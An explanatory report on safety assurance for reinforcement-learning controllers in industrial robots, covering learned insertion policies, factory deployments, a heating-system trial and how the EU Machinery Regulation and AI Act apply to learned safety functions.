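# Safety assurance for reinforcement learning in industrial robots, and how uncertainty estimates can support it

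## How learned robot controllers work and what machine safety asks of them

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. Engineers define a score, called the reward, rather than specifying how the robot should move. A training program then tries many thousands of actions and adjusts the controller to favour those that bring more reward. The trained function, now usually a neural network, is called the policy, and it turns what the robot senses into its next action. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence that an outsider can check, that a machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. This is hard to do for a learned policy because machine safety developed around equipment whose behaviour engineers can predict, and nobody can tell by inspecting a trained network what it will do in a situation it has not met.

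An imaginary factory cell, with invented numbers, serves as an example. A robot arm picks connectors from a tray and inserts them into housings under a learned policy. It moves at up to 1 m/s and inserts one connector every 10 seconds, or 2,880 in an eight-hour shift. A fence with a gate surrounds the arm, and a worker occasionally opens the gate to go in and refill the parts.

### States, actions and rewards

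The mathematical model behind reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, a transition function P and a distribution of starting states. At each step t, the system is in state s_t and the policy picks an action a_t. The next state follows with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), and the step earns the reward R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Engineers don't need to know P in advance, because the training program only needs to act and record what happens. This makes reinforcement learning attractive for jobs like insertion, where friction and tiny misalignments are hard to model by hand.

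Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Leverage Compliance*, trained policies for four real connector-assembly tasks, and their set-up shows what the symbols stand for in practice. Ten times a second, the policy receives two or three camera images and 18 numbers giving the position, orientation and velocity of the tool and the force and torque on it. It returns six numbers between −1 and 1, which the software scales to at most 5 mm of movement along each axis and 0.03 radians (about 1.7 degrees) of rotation about each. Completing the assembly adds 1 to the reward. Each step subtracts 0.01, and more is deducted when the policy keeps pushing against contact while the compliant controller beneath it gives way, or keeps pushing under high sideways force. An attempt ends with success or after 150 steps (15 seconds). The images and forces do not show exactly where two plastic edges touch,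 so Wang and colleagues treat the problem as partially observable, meaning that the policy acts on an observation that leaves out some of the state.

Most steps of an insertion earn no positive reward, so a policy that maximised only the next step's reward would learn nothing useful. Training instead maximises the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; Wang and colleagues set it to 0.97. A success 33 steps (3.3 seconds) away then counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a success at the 15-second limit for about 1 per cent, so faster insertions score higher even before the time penalty is applied.

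A value function gives the expected return. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, write V^π(s) for the expected return from state s under policy π, and Q^π(s, a) for the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. A state in which a connector rests squarely over its socket has a high value even if the robot has received no reward yet, while a state in which the connector is wedged at an angle has a low value. In the method that Wang and colleagues use, separate networks called critics learn to estimate Q, and the training program adjusts the policy towards actions with high estimates. It trains the critics to bring each step's estimate closer to the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next step. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives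 the full theory. Because a value is an average, a state can have an excellent expected return and still lead to an injury once in ten thousand times.

### From simulation to the robot

Training on a real robot takes time and breaks things, so engineers commonly start in a simulator. Imrie and colleagues require the simulator to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the robot's working environment. They add that a gap between simulation and reality may call for more training on the real robot. In *InsertAnything* (2026), however, a single policy trained only on a simulated hexagonal insertion succeeded in 95.0 per cent of attempts across eight new tasks on a real robot, without further training.

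Other groups train on the real robot from the start. In *SHaRe-RL*, Stranghöner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) trained a policy using 20 human demonstrations and three hours of practice on the arm, during which an operator could take over by pressing a button. The policy inserted an industrial connector in all 20 final trials and took 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for a human expert.

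Once training ends, engineers can freeze the policy, meaning that its weights no longer change, or let it keep learning in service. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, warn that a system may choose differently tomorrow because of what it learns in the meantime. This applies to a policy that keeps learning, whereas a frozen policy is a fixed function. If a frozen policy also outputs its single preferred action instead of drawing one at random, as Wang and colleagues had theirs do in the final trials, the same input always gives the same output, and earlier test results still describe the policy in use. However, conditions in the factory can still change, and the inputs can drift away from anything in training.

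### Where the policy sits

A robot can use a learned policy for just one part of its task. In Stranghöner and colleagues' robot, the top layer is a task planner that runs a hand-written sequence of steps, such as approach, coarse alignment and insertion, each with a condition that ends it. Only the fine insertion is learned, and the policy controls just three axes during that step. It sets target velocities ten times a second. A motion controller running 500 times a second converts these into forces and torques and sends them to the robot manufacturer's force controller, which commands the drives (the motors and power electronics at the joints).

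An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm between two outputs of a policy that runs ten times a second, so any faster reaction has to come from a lower layer or from outside the control chain. Stranghöner and colleagues limited force in the motion layer to 30 N in free movement, and lowered the limit to 5 N in contact. When they commanded 20 N against a rigid stop, the measured force settled to within 1 N of the 5 N target after 0.3 seconds on average. This protects connectors and grippers, but the limits are part of the normal control software, and the researchers claim no safety rating for them.

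The safety controller is separate from this chain. It reads the gate switch and the emergency stop buttons, and it can cut the drives' torque whatever the policy outputs. ISO 12100, the basic machine-safety standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2010), describes this gate arrangement as an interlocking guard. The dangerous movement cannot run until the gate is closed, opening the gate triggers a stop, and closing it again does not by itself restart the arm.

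### Dropped parts and injured workers

Wang and colleagues' policies succeeded in 94 of 100 trials. At that rate, the hypothetical arm would fail about 173 insertions per shift. That would be very poor for a production line, but a failed insertion is not in itself harm under ISO 12100, which defines harm as physical injury or damage to health and expressly excludes damage to property. Bragg and Habli define harm more broadly, to include damage to assets and the environment, but they also observe that a wrong decision need not harm anyone.

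The reverse case, in which a machine does its task well but kills someone, is more serious. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* recounts the death of Robert Williams at a Ford factory in Michigan in 1979. He had climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. Learning does not by itself prevent such accidents. Wang and colleagues' reward has terms for completion, time and contact force, but none for harm to people. If the arm pinned someone's hand while seating a connector, the only penalty would be a small one for the extra force.

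Machine safety therefore starts from how people can get hurt. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the moving arm. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to it, here when the worker is inside the fence and the arm can move. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In a risk assessment, the designer sets the limits of the machine, including foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each and judges whether it needs reducing. Foreseeable misuse would include wedging the gate open to save time or climbing the fence, which is how Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, came within reach of the robot that killed him in 1981. To reduce a risk, the designer first changes the design, then adds safeguards, and only then relies on warnings and instructions. ISO also cautions against treating an absence of accidents as a sign of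 low risk.

Stopping the arm when the gate opens is a safety function because its failure would immediately increase the risk of injury. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, grades the reliability of such functions in performance levels from a to e. According to a guide to the standard by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, each level combines requirements for the control system's structure with an estimate of how often it fails dangerously per hour. For level d, which the guide uses in a worked example of the manual reset of a robot cell, the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours. At the imaginary cell's pace, the robot would make 360 million insertions in that time, whereas Wang and colleagues ran 100 evaluation trials. These figures are not directly comparable, since a botched insertion is not a dangerous failure,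 but the difference in scale explains why an engineer would assign the safety function to a gate switch and a safety controller instead of the policy.

A safety function has to bring the machine into a safe state, in which it no longer endangers anyone. For the arm, this usually means standing still with the motor torque removed. Stopping this way can still be dangerous, because a raised arm can sag when its motors lose torque, and an arm that has trapped a hand may hold it there once the brakes lock. Bragg and Habli therefore ask for evidence about the transition into the safe state as well as about the state itself.

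The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as specific connector types, a particular tray layout, the hall lights on, and nobody inside the fence while the arm moves. It resembles ISO's limits of the machine but must be more detailed, because a change in lighting that doesn't affect a conventional program can change what a camera-based policy does. The assurance case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe within that domain. The law determines who must provide what evidence, and for which machines.

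### Why checking the code gets little hold

Ordinary software verification checks code against a specification. This works well for the gate interlock because the specification fits on one line (if the gate is open, the drives have no torque) and the program has few enough branches for a tester to check them all.

A policy gives a reviewer much less to check. Its code, which repeatedly multiplies, adds and applies a simple curve, is short and probably correct. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine the policy's behaviour. Stranghöner and colleagues' policy is small by current standards, yet the connections between its two hidden layers alone hold 65,536 weights, none of which has a meaning that a reviewer could compare with a requirement. Its input includes a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, nearly 50,000 numbers, so nobody can test every input. The code also has no branches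 that a tester could use to sort the inputs into a few classes and try one of each. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues conclude that deep networks have too many parameters for standard verification, and add that these networks often give wrong outputs with high confidence.

The missing specification is arguably the worse problem. Imrie and colleagues point out that "safe" is hard to define for a single pair of state and action, and that engineers have to analyse the sequence of steps. A push of 5 mm to the left is correct if the connector sits 5 mm too far to the right, harmless in free air, and wrong if the housing has already jammed. Fault analysis is difficult for a related reason. Traditional methods, as Bragg and Habli describe them, look for identifiable components that break or malfunction, but when a policy forces a connector into the wrong slot, every component may be working as built.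 The definition of failure in ISO 12100 explicitly excludes items consisting only of software.

Ordinary software tests are still useful because plenty of conventional code surrounds the network. This code scales the sensor readings, converts the policy's outputs into millimetres and clips commands at the edge of the workspace. A sign error in this code could send the arm the wrong way at every step, and ordinary tests will find it.

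### Two kinds of uncertainty, and unfamiliar situations

If nobody can establish in advance what a policy will do in every situation, it would help to know when to trust its output less. That depends on the source of the uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. For example, each connector sits in the gripper at a slightly different tilt, too small for the camera to show, so the same approach sometimes succeeds and sometimes catches the rim. Another million insertions would give a more precise estimate of the odds but would not change them. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training experience. If the training data contain only a few insertions of a rare connector, the policy has little to base its output on, and a few hundred more practice insertions would probably help. Changing the equipment can change which kind of uncertainty applies, since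 a second camera that shows the tilt would let the policy learn to correct for it.

A situation is out-of-distribution if it differs from those in the training data, as when a supplier switches from matt black housings to glossy white ones. Schmoeller Roza and colleagues simulated such a change for a warehouse vehicle trained to steer around blue and dark red obstacles by introducing green ones of other shapes. Epistemic uncertainty should be high in such cases, but experiments are needed to show whether an estimator detects this. In the simulation, only some of the vehicle's crashes coincided with high estimates.

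An unfamiliar input can be harmless, since the white housing may go in as easily as the black one. The input can also look familiar when a person is in danger. If the policy's cameras are on the wrist and point at the connector, a worker standing behind the arm does not appear in the image, so even an ideal measure of the policy's uncertainty would stay low.

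## Where reinforcement learning is used in industry and what keeps it out

Most industrial robots still run programs that an engineer wrote by hand. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, judges that researchers still evaluate most learned approaches in simulation or laboratories, and that rule-based systems are still the norm on factory lines. This is an impression rather than a count of plants. A few deployments since then complicate this picture, although most of the figures come from the companies that sell the robots.

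### What runs in plants in 2025 and 2026

Among industrial uses of reinforcement learning, walking inspection robots are the closest to an ordinary product. Boston Dynamics and ANYbotics sell four-legged robots that patrol industrial sites, and both companies say they use reinforcement learning in the software that moves the legs. Mistakes in walking are relatively tolerable, since a robot that slips on a grating can often get up and finish its round.

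The most publicised use on a production line is a pilot by AGIBOT, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, and Longcheer, a contract manufacturer that builds tablets in Nanchang. The Robot Report's *AgiBot deploys its Real-World Reinforcement Learning system* (2025) describes how the robots trained on the factory floor. AGIBOT claimed that a robot learns a new skill within tens of minutes and then completes 100 per cent of its tasks. The article gives no number of trials and describes the test conditions as near-production.

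According to Yicai Global's *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes*, the robots started on a secondary line in December 2025 and moved to the main line in March 2026. They pick tablets off a conveyor, insert them into test equipment and separate the good ones from the defective. In April, AGIBOT (2026) claimed a success rate above 99 per cent at about 3,000 tablets per shift. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) repeats the company's stronger claim of 2,283 tasks without an error. It also gives a time of 18 to 20 seconds per operation, so a single robot could finish at most 1,600 operations in eight hours. The 2,283 tasks must therefore cover several robots or include more than one task per operation.

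The June figures are better still. AGIBOT (2026) broadcast six days of work from the line and reported 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99 per cent, which implies six or seven failures. The line produced 17,625 tablets over the same days, so each tablet needed between three and four tasks, and the failure rate per tablet could be nearly four times the rate per task, or about one tablet in 2,700.

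Accounts of the run differ. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) says eight robots worked on the line continuously, day and night. Yicai Global reports working hours of 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., or 66 hours over six days, which is consistent with AGIBOT's total of more than 64 hours. Yicai Global also reports that one robot lost communication with the test equipment early on, interrupting the inspection cycle.

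The AGIBOT robots do production work, but nobody independent of the company appears to have measured their reliability. It is also unclear how much of their performance is due to reinforcement learning. AGIBOT credits it along with simulation-based validation and on-device computing, but does not explain which movements a learned policy controls.

A more fully documented factory trial used no reinforcement learning. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a two-armed robot that inserted and soldered three cables per motor on a live line at their own company, Neuromeka. The learned parts of the cell came from imitation learning and a related method, in which a network copies or infers the right movement from recorded human examples, without using a reward. Each task required less than 20 minutes of data. In 5 hours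 10 minutes the robot made 108 motors, and 322 of its 324 operations (99.4 per cent) succeeded. If the two failures fell on different motors, 106 of the 108 motors (98.1 per cent) came out right first time.

General robot models refined with reinforcement learning are mostly still in the laboratory. *RL-100* (2025) reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials across eight tasks on real robots, including folding towels, pouring and unscrewing. Training starts with human demonstrations and continues with reinforcement learning on the robot. The policies are small, but *RL-100* proposes the same method for much larger models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Stranghöner and colleagues think it is still open whether such methods transfer to specialised assembly, where the parts look unlike the general training data and examples are scarce.

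### What 99 per cent means at production rate

A laboratory would report success rates of 99, 99.9 and 99.99 per cent as excellent, but the differences between them matter greatly to a production manager. The imaginary connector cell makes 2,880 insertions per shift. About 29 of them fail at 99 per cent success, and about 3 fail at 99.9 per cent. At 99.99 per cent, there is one failure every three or four shifts.

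Each repair in Kim and colleagues' trial took about 47 seconds. At roughly that rate, 29 repairs take 23 minutes out of a shift, and three take a little over two minutes. Poor reliability can also raise the risk of injury. In a fenced cell, someone has to open the gate for each repair, so 29 extra repairs put a person next to the arm 29 more times per shift and give workers a good reason to wedge the gate open.

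A robot can retry a failed attempt only if it detects the failure. If the second attempt also succeeded 99 per cent of the time, regardless of why the first had failed, the 29 failures per shift would fall to about 0.3. Retries help less in practice, because a bent pin that spoils the first attempt will probably spoil the second. Failures can also go undetected. In both of the failures that Kim and colleagues recorded, the software that detects a finished insertion triggered too early, so the robot left the cable loose and carried on. An operator found the fault later during quality control.

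Small trials can't distinguish between these levels of reliability. A policy that fails 0.3 per cent of the time, or about nine times per shift in the imaginary cell, has a one-in-twenty chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. A policy that fails one time in ten has about a one-in-eight chance of matching the 20 successes out of 20 that Stranghöner and colleagues reported.

### Practice, rewards and what the sensors miss

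For years, researchers have described obstacles to using reinforcement learning in industry. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Optimization in Automation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2025), first presented at a 2024 conference, lists the amount of training data required, safety, interpretability, transfer between tasks and integration into real systems. The survey did not measure any of these, but newer experiments show how some of them arise.

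A policy that starts from nothing needs a lot of practice because it must succeed by accident before it can learn from a reward for success. With a clearance of a few tenths of a millimetre, that rarely happens. When Stranghöner and colleagues removed the human demonstrations and corrections, their method's success rate after three hours fell from 100 to 35 per cent. They ran each variant only twice and tested it on 20 trials, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Someone must therefore record the demonstrations and then sit by the robot, ready to take over.

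Engineers can try to speed up training by rewarding partial progress, but training then improves the partial progress, which may have little to do with finishing the task. One of Stranghöner and colleagues' comparison policies earned more reward the closer the connector came to its final height. During training, the arm hovered above the opening and seldom lined up with it, because getting the angle right barely changed the reward. The policy succeeded in 5 per cent of trials, the same as random movements. It also lacked demonstrations and hand-written task steps, so its poor performance can't be attributed to the reward alone.

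Partial observation causes a different kind of failure that more practice may not fix. In Kim and colleagues' cell, the camera images were too coarse to show whether a cable had stuck at the edge of its hole. The engineers put a force sensor under the motor instead. When the force gets too high, the robot pulls the cable back by 2.5 to 4 mm and tries again.

### A learned controller on a real heating system

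The clearest measured example of the gap between simulation and a real plant comes from outside robotics. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a controller for the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Two gas-fired units produce both heat and electricity, a boiler adds heat, and a storage tank lets the factory produce heat when electricity prices are favourable. Every three minutes, the controller decides which units run, at which of two temperature settings, and whether the tank charges or discharges.

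The policy trained in a simulator that engineers had calibrated with measurements from the plant. In a two-day check, the simulated electricity total came within 6 per cent of the real one, and the gas total within 5 per cent. The researchers then compared the policy with the existing rule-based controller on 90 simulated days and three real ones.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
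|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean runtime of the heat-and-power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18 per cent. On the real system, it cost slightly more than the rule-based controller, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. The cost difference of 0.3 cents is weak evidence, because the test lasted only three days and the two real runs began with different tank temperatures, but the larger shortfall is harder to dismiss. A simulator can apparently get the totals about right and still be wrong about details that a policy depends on.

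In simulation, the heat-and-power units ran for 15.6 hours at a time under the rules but only 4.4 under the policy, and frequent starts wear them out. The policy still collected more total reward, because the reward was a weighted sum in which savings elsewhere could outweigh the extra starts. Someone had to choose those weights without a market price for wear or for a lukewarm building.

The policy also failed to shift production to hours with favourable prices, which was its attraction. It kept switching the tank between charging and discharging and left the second heat-and-power unit off. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to the reward weights, the discount factor and the absence of forecasts in the policy's input, though they didn't test these separately. The discount factor is a plausible cause. A day contains 480 three-minute steps, so with a γ of 0.99 (an illustrative value),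 a saving made a day later counts for 0.8 per cent of an immediate one.

Despite all this, the factory did not lose its heat supply. The policy issued only high-level commands, while the plant's programmable logic controller, the industrial computer that runs pumps and valves, still ran the local control loops. If the temperature in the buffer tank left the permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the rule-based controller took over until the temperature returned to that range.

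The layered arrangement and the warning about simulators also apply to industrial robots, which have similar trouble with weights and missing inputs. However, the gap between simulation and reality can be much smaller for a short insertion, as the 95 per cent success of *InsertAnything*'s simulation-trained policy suggests. The gap is also easier to measure on robots, because a cell can run a thousand real insertions in under three hours, whereas the heating system needs days for a single comparison.

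The fallback transfers least well to robots. A tank of hot water cools slowly, so the rules have time to take over, but a fallback for a moving arm has only a fraction of a second to act. The heating plant also had a conventional controller that could do the whole job. A factory that turns to learning because no script can insert the connector has no such controller, so its fallback will usually be to stop the arm or back it away.

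### Integration, upkeep and cost

A policy must work with controllers that other companies built. Lademann and colleagues complain that manufacturers often don't disclose the logic inside their equipment, so whoever builds the simulator has to guess it. Faults also occur at the boundaries between machines, such as the interruption at Longcheer, which better training of the arm's movements would not have prevented.

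Upkeep is a recurring expense because equipment ages and plants add machines or change suppliers. In the heating case, Lademann and colleagues expect such changes to require a revised simulator, new training and another search for good training settings. A worn gripper or a new housing could have the same effect in the connector cell. Each retraining also makes the old test results obsolete. AGIBOT claims to retrain within minutes, but even if that is true, it leaves out the tests that must follow, which can easily take longer than the training. An uncertainty estimate might help to show when retraining is due, but the estimator would need checking again too.

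The firms that might gain most from reinforcement learning have few people with the skills to use it. Stranghöner and colleagues write that small and medium-sized manufacturers typically lack automation experts, although they depend on frequent product changes. Even Kim and colleagues, who are professional robot builders, spent more than a year on development and on-site integration. In April, AGIBOT advertised line integration within 36 hours, but a Longcheer manager quoted in the same announcement spoke of four months. Both figures may be correct if the 36 hours cover only installation, but four months is the better figure for planning.

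The conventional alternative is a fixture that holds every part in the same place and a program that repeats the same motion. When parts vary too much for that, Kim and colleagues say, a precise 3D camera can sometimes make the conventional approach work. Such cameras are expensive, whereas their learned controllers used ordinary colour images. They estimate that automating the soldering raises the output of that production stage by 81 to 99 per cent and that of the whole motor line by about 5 per cent. They calculated these gains from measured cycle times and did not observe them over months of production.

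Operators also have to accept the machine. Lademann and colleagues suspect that operators will resist a policy that behaves differently from the controller they know, even if it performs well. This is plausible, but they did not survey the operators. The evidence on upkeep and skills is similarly limited, since it comes from developers' experience. The figures for practice time, simulation and production reliability come from small experiments.

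Proving safety is hardest where people and robots share a space. Behind a fence with an interlocked gate, most of the proof can rest on conventional equipment. Kim and colleagues' robot worked without a fence, and a neural network slowed or stopped the arms when it detected people in a laser scanner's data. They describe this monitor as a research prototype and do not address certification. Their five hours of operation therefore show that the arrangement can keep a line moving, but provide little evidence of how often it would miss a person. Proving safety is also harder because it is unclear which legal requirements apply to a learned controller.

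### A readiness score for general robot models

Buyers may hope that a general-purpose model will remove much of this engineering. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) examines how close such models are to industrial use. A robotic foundation model is a network trained on varied data so that engineers can adapt it to many tasks or robots with little extra work. The assessment covers these models whether or not they were trained with reinforcement learning.

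The researchers, two of whom work at Siemens, read 125 articles on industrial robotics in depth and identified eleven areas of need, including safety, real-time performance and integration. They turned these into 149 yes-or-no criteria. They then had a language model, GPT-5.1, assess the papers on 324 robot models, one paper and one criterion at a time, for a total of 48,276 decisions. They instructed it to answer no unless the paper clearly supported a yes.

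The best-scoring model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12 per cent of the criteria. About three-quarters of the models met at least one criterion on adaptability, but only 7.1 per cent met one on cost and integration, 4.9 per cent on real-time performance, and 3.4 per cent on safety and compliance. Some 81 per cent of the papers contained material relevant to reacting to hazards in real time, yet only one model met the criterion for doing so. Kube and colleagues found no clear improvement from year to year.

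To check the method, an expert graded three of the papers by hand and agreed with the language model on 96.6 per cent of 447 decisions. That figure overstates how well the method works, because nearly every answer is no. The published error rates imply that the language model missed 7 of the 31 criteria that the expert counted as met, and counted 8 as met that the expert rejected. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the language model's total for this sample was 32, one more than the expert's, although Kube and colleagues call their scores a cautious lower bound.

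A larger reservation is that Kube and colleagues graded research papers, not robots. A paper that doesn't mention maintenance logs gets a "no" even if the eventual product keeps them. The low scores are good evidence that researchers rarely document what a plant needs, but weaker evidence that the models could not provide it. Some gaps are physical, though. Kube and colleagues point out that a high-end graphics processor can draw more than twice the power of a typical collaborative robot arm, so a model that needs one may cost more to run than the arm it controls.

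Several of the criteria concern whether a model provides an estimate of its own confidence. Kube and colleagues argue that trust requires calibrated estimates, which match how often the robot actually succeeds, and that raw success rates are no substitute. An operator who knows only that the success rate is 99 per cent cannot tell which of the next 100 insertions to watch.

### Narrow uses that may already pay

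The outlook is better for narrow applications. A cell that inserts one family of connectors does not need a general-purpose robot, and most of the 149 criteria may not matter to it. Kim and colleagues kept a conventional task scheduler and pre-taught motions, and used learning only where parts varied or cables bent. Stranghöner and colleagues used learning only for the last stage of the insertion. At Longcheer, the robots load and unload test stations, where a failure usually causes only a delay. In each case, learning handles a small part of the work, and the surrounding equipment can catch many of the mistakes.

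This objection seems right about feasibility. It is less certain that such uses pay, because the evidence consists of AGIBOT's claims and Neuromeka's estimate for its own factory, and both companies sell robots. Still, a plant that already has a fence, a quality check and a nearby operator can try a narrow use at modest risk.

For the connector cell, a sensible engineer would start with a fixture and a scripted motion. If the parts vary too much for that, imitation learning is the next option, since it needs no reward and no trial and error on the machine. Reinforcement learning becomes worth the extra effort when imitation is too slow or too unreliable. In Stranghöner and colleagues' comparison, an imitation-trained version of the same system levelled off at 80 per cent success and 7.4 seconds per insertion, while the reinforcement-learning version took 3.5 seconds. Either speed would be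 enough for the imaginary cell, which makes one insertion every 10 seconds, but a failure rate of one in five would be unacceptable.

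## Finding the laws and standards that apply

A plant operator who wants to try a learned controller in a narrow role has to find out which rules cover the controller. European law neither forbids reinforcement learning in factories nor approves it in general. What the manufacturer has to prove, and to whom, depends largely on whether the learned part protects people.

The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, and the directive governs new machines until then. Industry has pressed for the cybersecurity requirements to start later, but the Commission expected no delay in April, according to the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French organisation that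 follows occupational risks in Europe, still gave the January date in August, after the latest amendment.

The duties fall on the manufacturer, which under the Machinery Regulation includes a firm that builds a machine for its own use. A robot arm that arrives without a gripper or a task is normally "partly completed machinery", and its maker supplies a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions. Whoever combines the arm, gripper, fence and policy into a working cell must declare that the whole cell conforms and put the CE marking on it. If the plant builds the imaginary connector cell itself, it takes on these duties. The Regulation exempts machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories, but a pilot on a production line is unlikely to qualify.

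Retraining the policy can count as a "substantial modification" of the machine. A digital change counts as one if the manufacturer did not foresee it, if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and if the machine then needs certain kinds of further protection, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety control system. A company that makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. A manufacturer who expects to retrain the policy should therefore describe the retraining and its limits in the original risk assessment.

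### Does the learned part perform a safety function?

The EU Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that "serves to fulfil a protective measure" and whose failure could increase a risk. ISO's definition is similar but requires that the increase be immediate. The connector policy is not a safety function under the EU definition, because seating a connector protects nobody. The gate interlock is one, as is a network that stops the arm when a worker approaches, or a policy that the cell's builder relies on to steer the arm around people.

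Whether an uncertainty estimate is part of a safety function depends on how it is used. If the arm slows down at high uncertainty just to avoid bending pins, the estimate serves production. But if the risk assessment relies on the same slowdown to protect a worker's hand, the estimator is part of a safety function and needs evidence appropriate to that role.

A safety *component* is narrower. It is a part, including software, that performs a safety function and that a company places on the market independently. A person-detection network is a safety component if a firm sells it separately, but an embedded system if a cell builder trains it for its own machine. The difference affects which assessment procedure applies.

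The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also uses the term "safety component", but more broadly. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of the amendment that revised the definition. An AI component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used solely for automation, convenience or performance optimisation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

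That exception is difficult to apply to robots because moving an arm is automation, but an arm that moves at the wrong moment can injure someone. If the robot is behind a fence with a working interlock, the manufacturer can argue that a faulty policy endangers nobody. Without the fence, the same policy could be a safety component under the AI Act even though it has no protective purpose.

### Is a frozen policy "self-evolving"?

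Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the products that need special assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises the six categories in Part A, for which a third-party check is compulsory. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. The fifth, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) counts among the additions to the old list, covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The sixth covers machines with such systems built in, but the check is compulsory only for those systems. Industrial robots as such are not on the list.

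The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, describes two readings. The narrow reading covers only systems that keep learning in service. The broad reading, which Intertek favours, covers any system whose behaviour came from training, even if engineers freeze its weights afterwards. Intertek explicitly includes frozen reinforcement learning systems. Since most deployed machine learning is frozen, the broad reading would put nearly every learned safety function in Part A.

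Intertek argues that the risk comes from how learned systems behave, and that they remain unpredictable after learning stops. This is a reasonable point about safety, because freezing the weights does not make them easier to inspect. The Regulation's criteria for adding products to Part A also give the argument some support. They include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technology, and both apply to frozen networks. However, Intertek cites only unnamed research and expert interpretations for its reading of the Regulation, and it sells assurance services for AI systems.

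The wording supports the opposite reading. The entry already contains the phrase "using machine learning approaches", so if every trained network were self-evolving, the word "self-evolving" would be redundant. Annex III, which contains the essential health and safety requirements, requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of self-evolving behaviour over the machine's life. That makes most sense for a machine that changes after sale. The history of the law doesn't settle the dispute, because the officials preparing it worried both about updates that alter a machine's behaviour after sale and about whether a manufacturer can fully assess machine learning beforehand.

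Based on the text alone, the narrow reading seems stronger. Under that reading, however, the compulsory check would rarely apply, because few manufacturers would let a safety function modify itself in service.

The Commission's guide to the Regulation may eventually address this question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, none of them on AI. The editorial group had not yet fully agreed on its draft about AI-supported safety functions. The guide will not be binding. A manufacturer that uses a frozen network in a safety function would be wise to plan for Part A and get a written opinion from an assessment body before fixing the design.

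### When a third party has to check the machine

A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products under the Regulation. Whether the manufacturer needs one depends on where the product appears in Annex I.

| Position in Annex I | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|
| Part A | A notified body, always |
| Part B | The manufacturer, if it applies harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
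| Not listed | The manufacturer |

A notified body can examine a sample of the design, after which the manufacturer declares that each unit matches it. The body can instead assess the manufacturer's whole quality system or verify a single machine, which suits a one-off cell. If no notified body takes part, the manufacturer must still prepare the technical documentation and carry out the assessment. National authorities can ask for the source code or programming logic in that documentation if they need it to check conformity.

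The "self-evolving" dispute matters less in practice because Part B includes logic units that perform safety functions and devices that detect people. Suppose a company sells a frozen person-detection network as a separate product. If the network belongs in Part A, a notified body must assess it. If it belongs in Part B, the manufacturer could avoid that assessment only by following harmonised standards for everything relevant. EUROGIP found in August 2026 that no harmonised standard under the Regulation dealt with AI yet, so for now a notified body must assess the network in either case.

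The dispute matters much more when a builder embeds a network in its own machine. The broad reading puts that network in the sixth category of Part A, but on the narrow reading Annex I does not list a frozen network embedded in an otherwise unlisted machine, so the builder could assess it alone.

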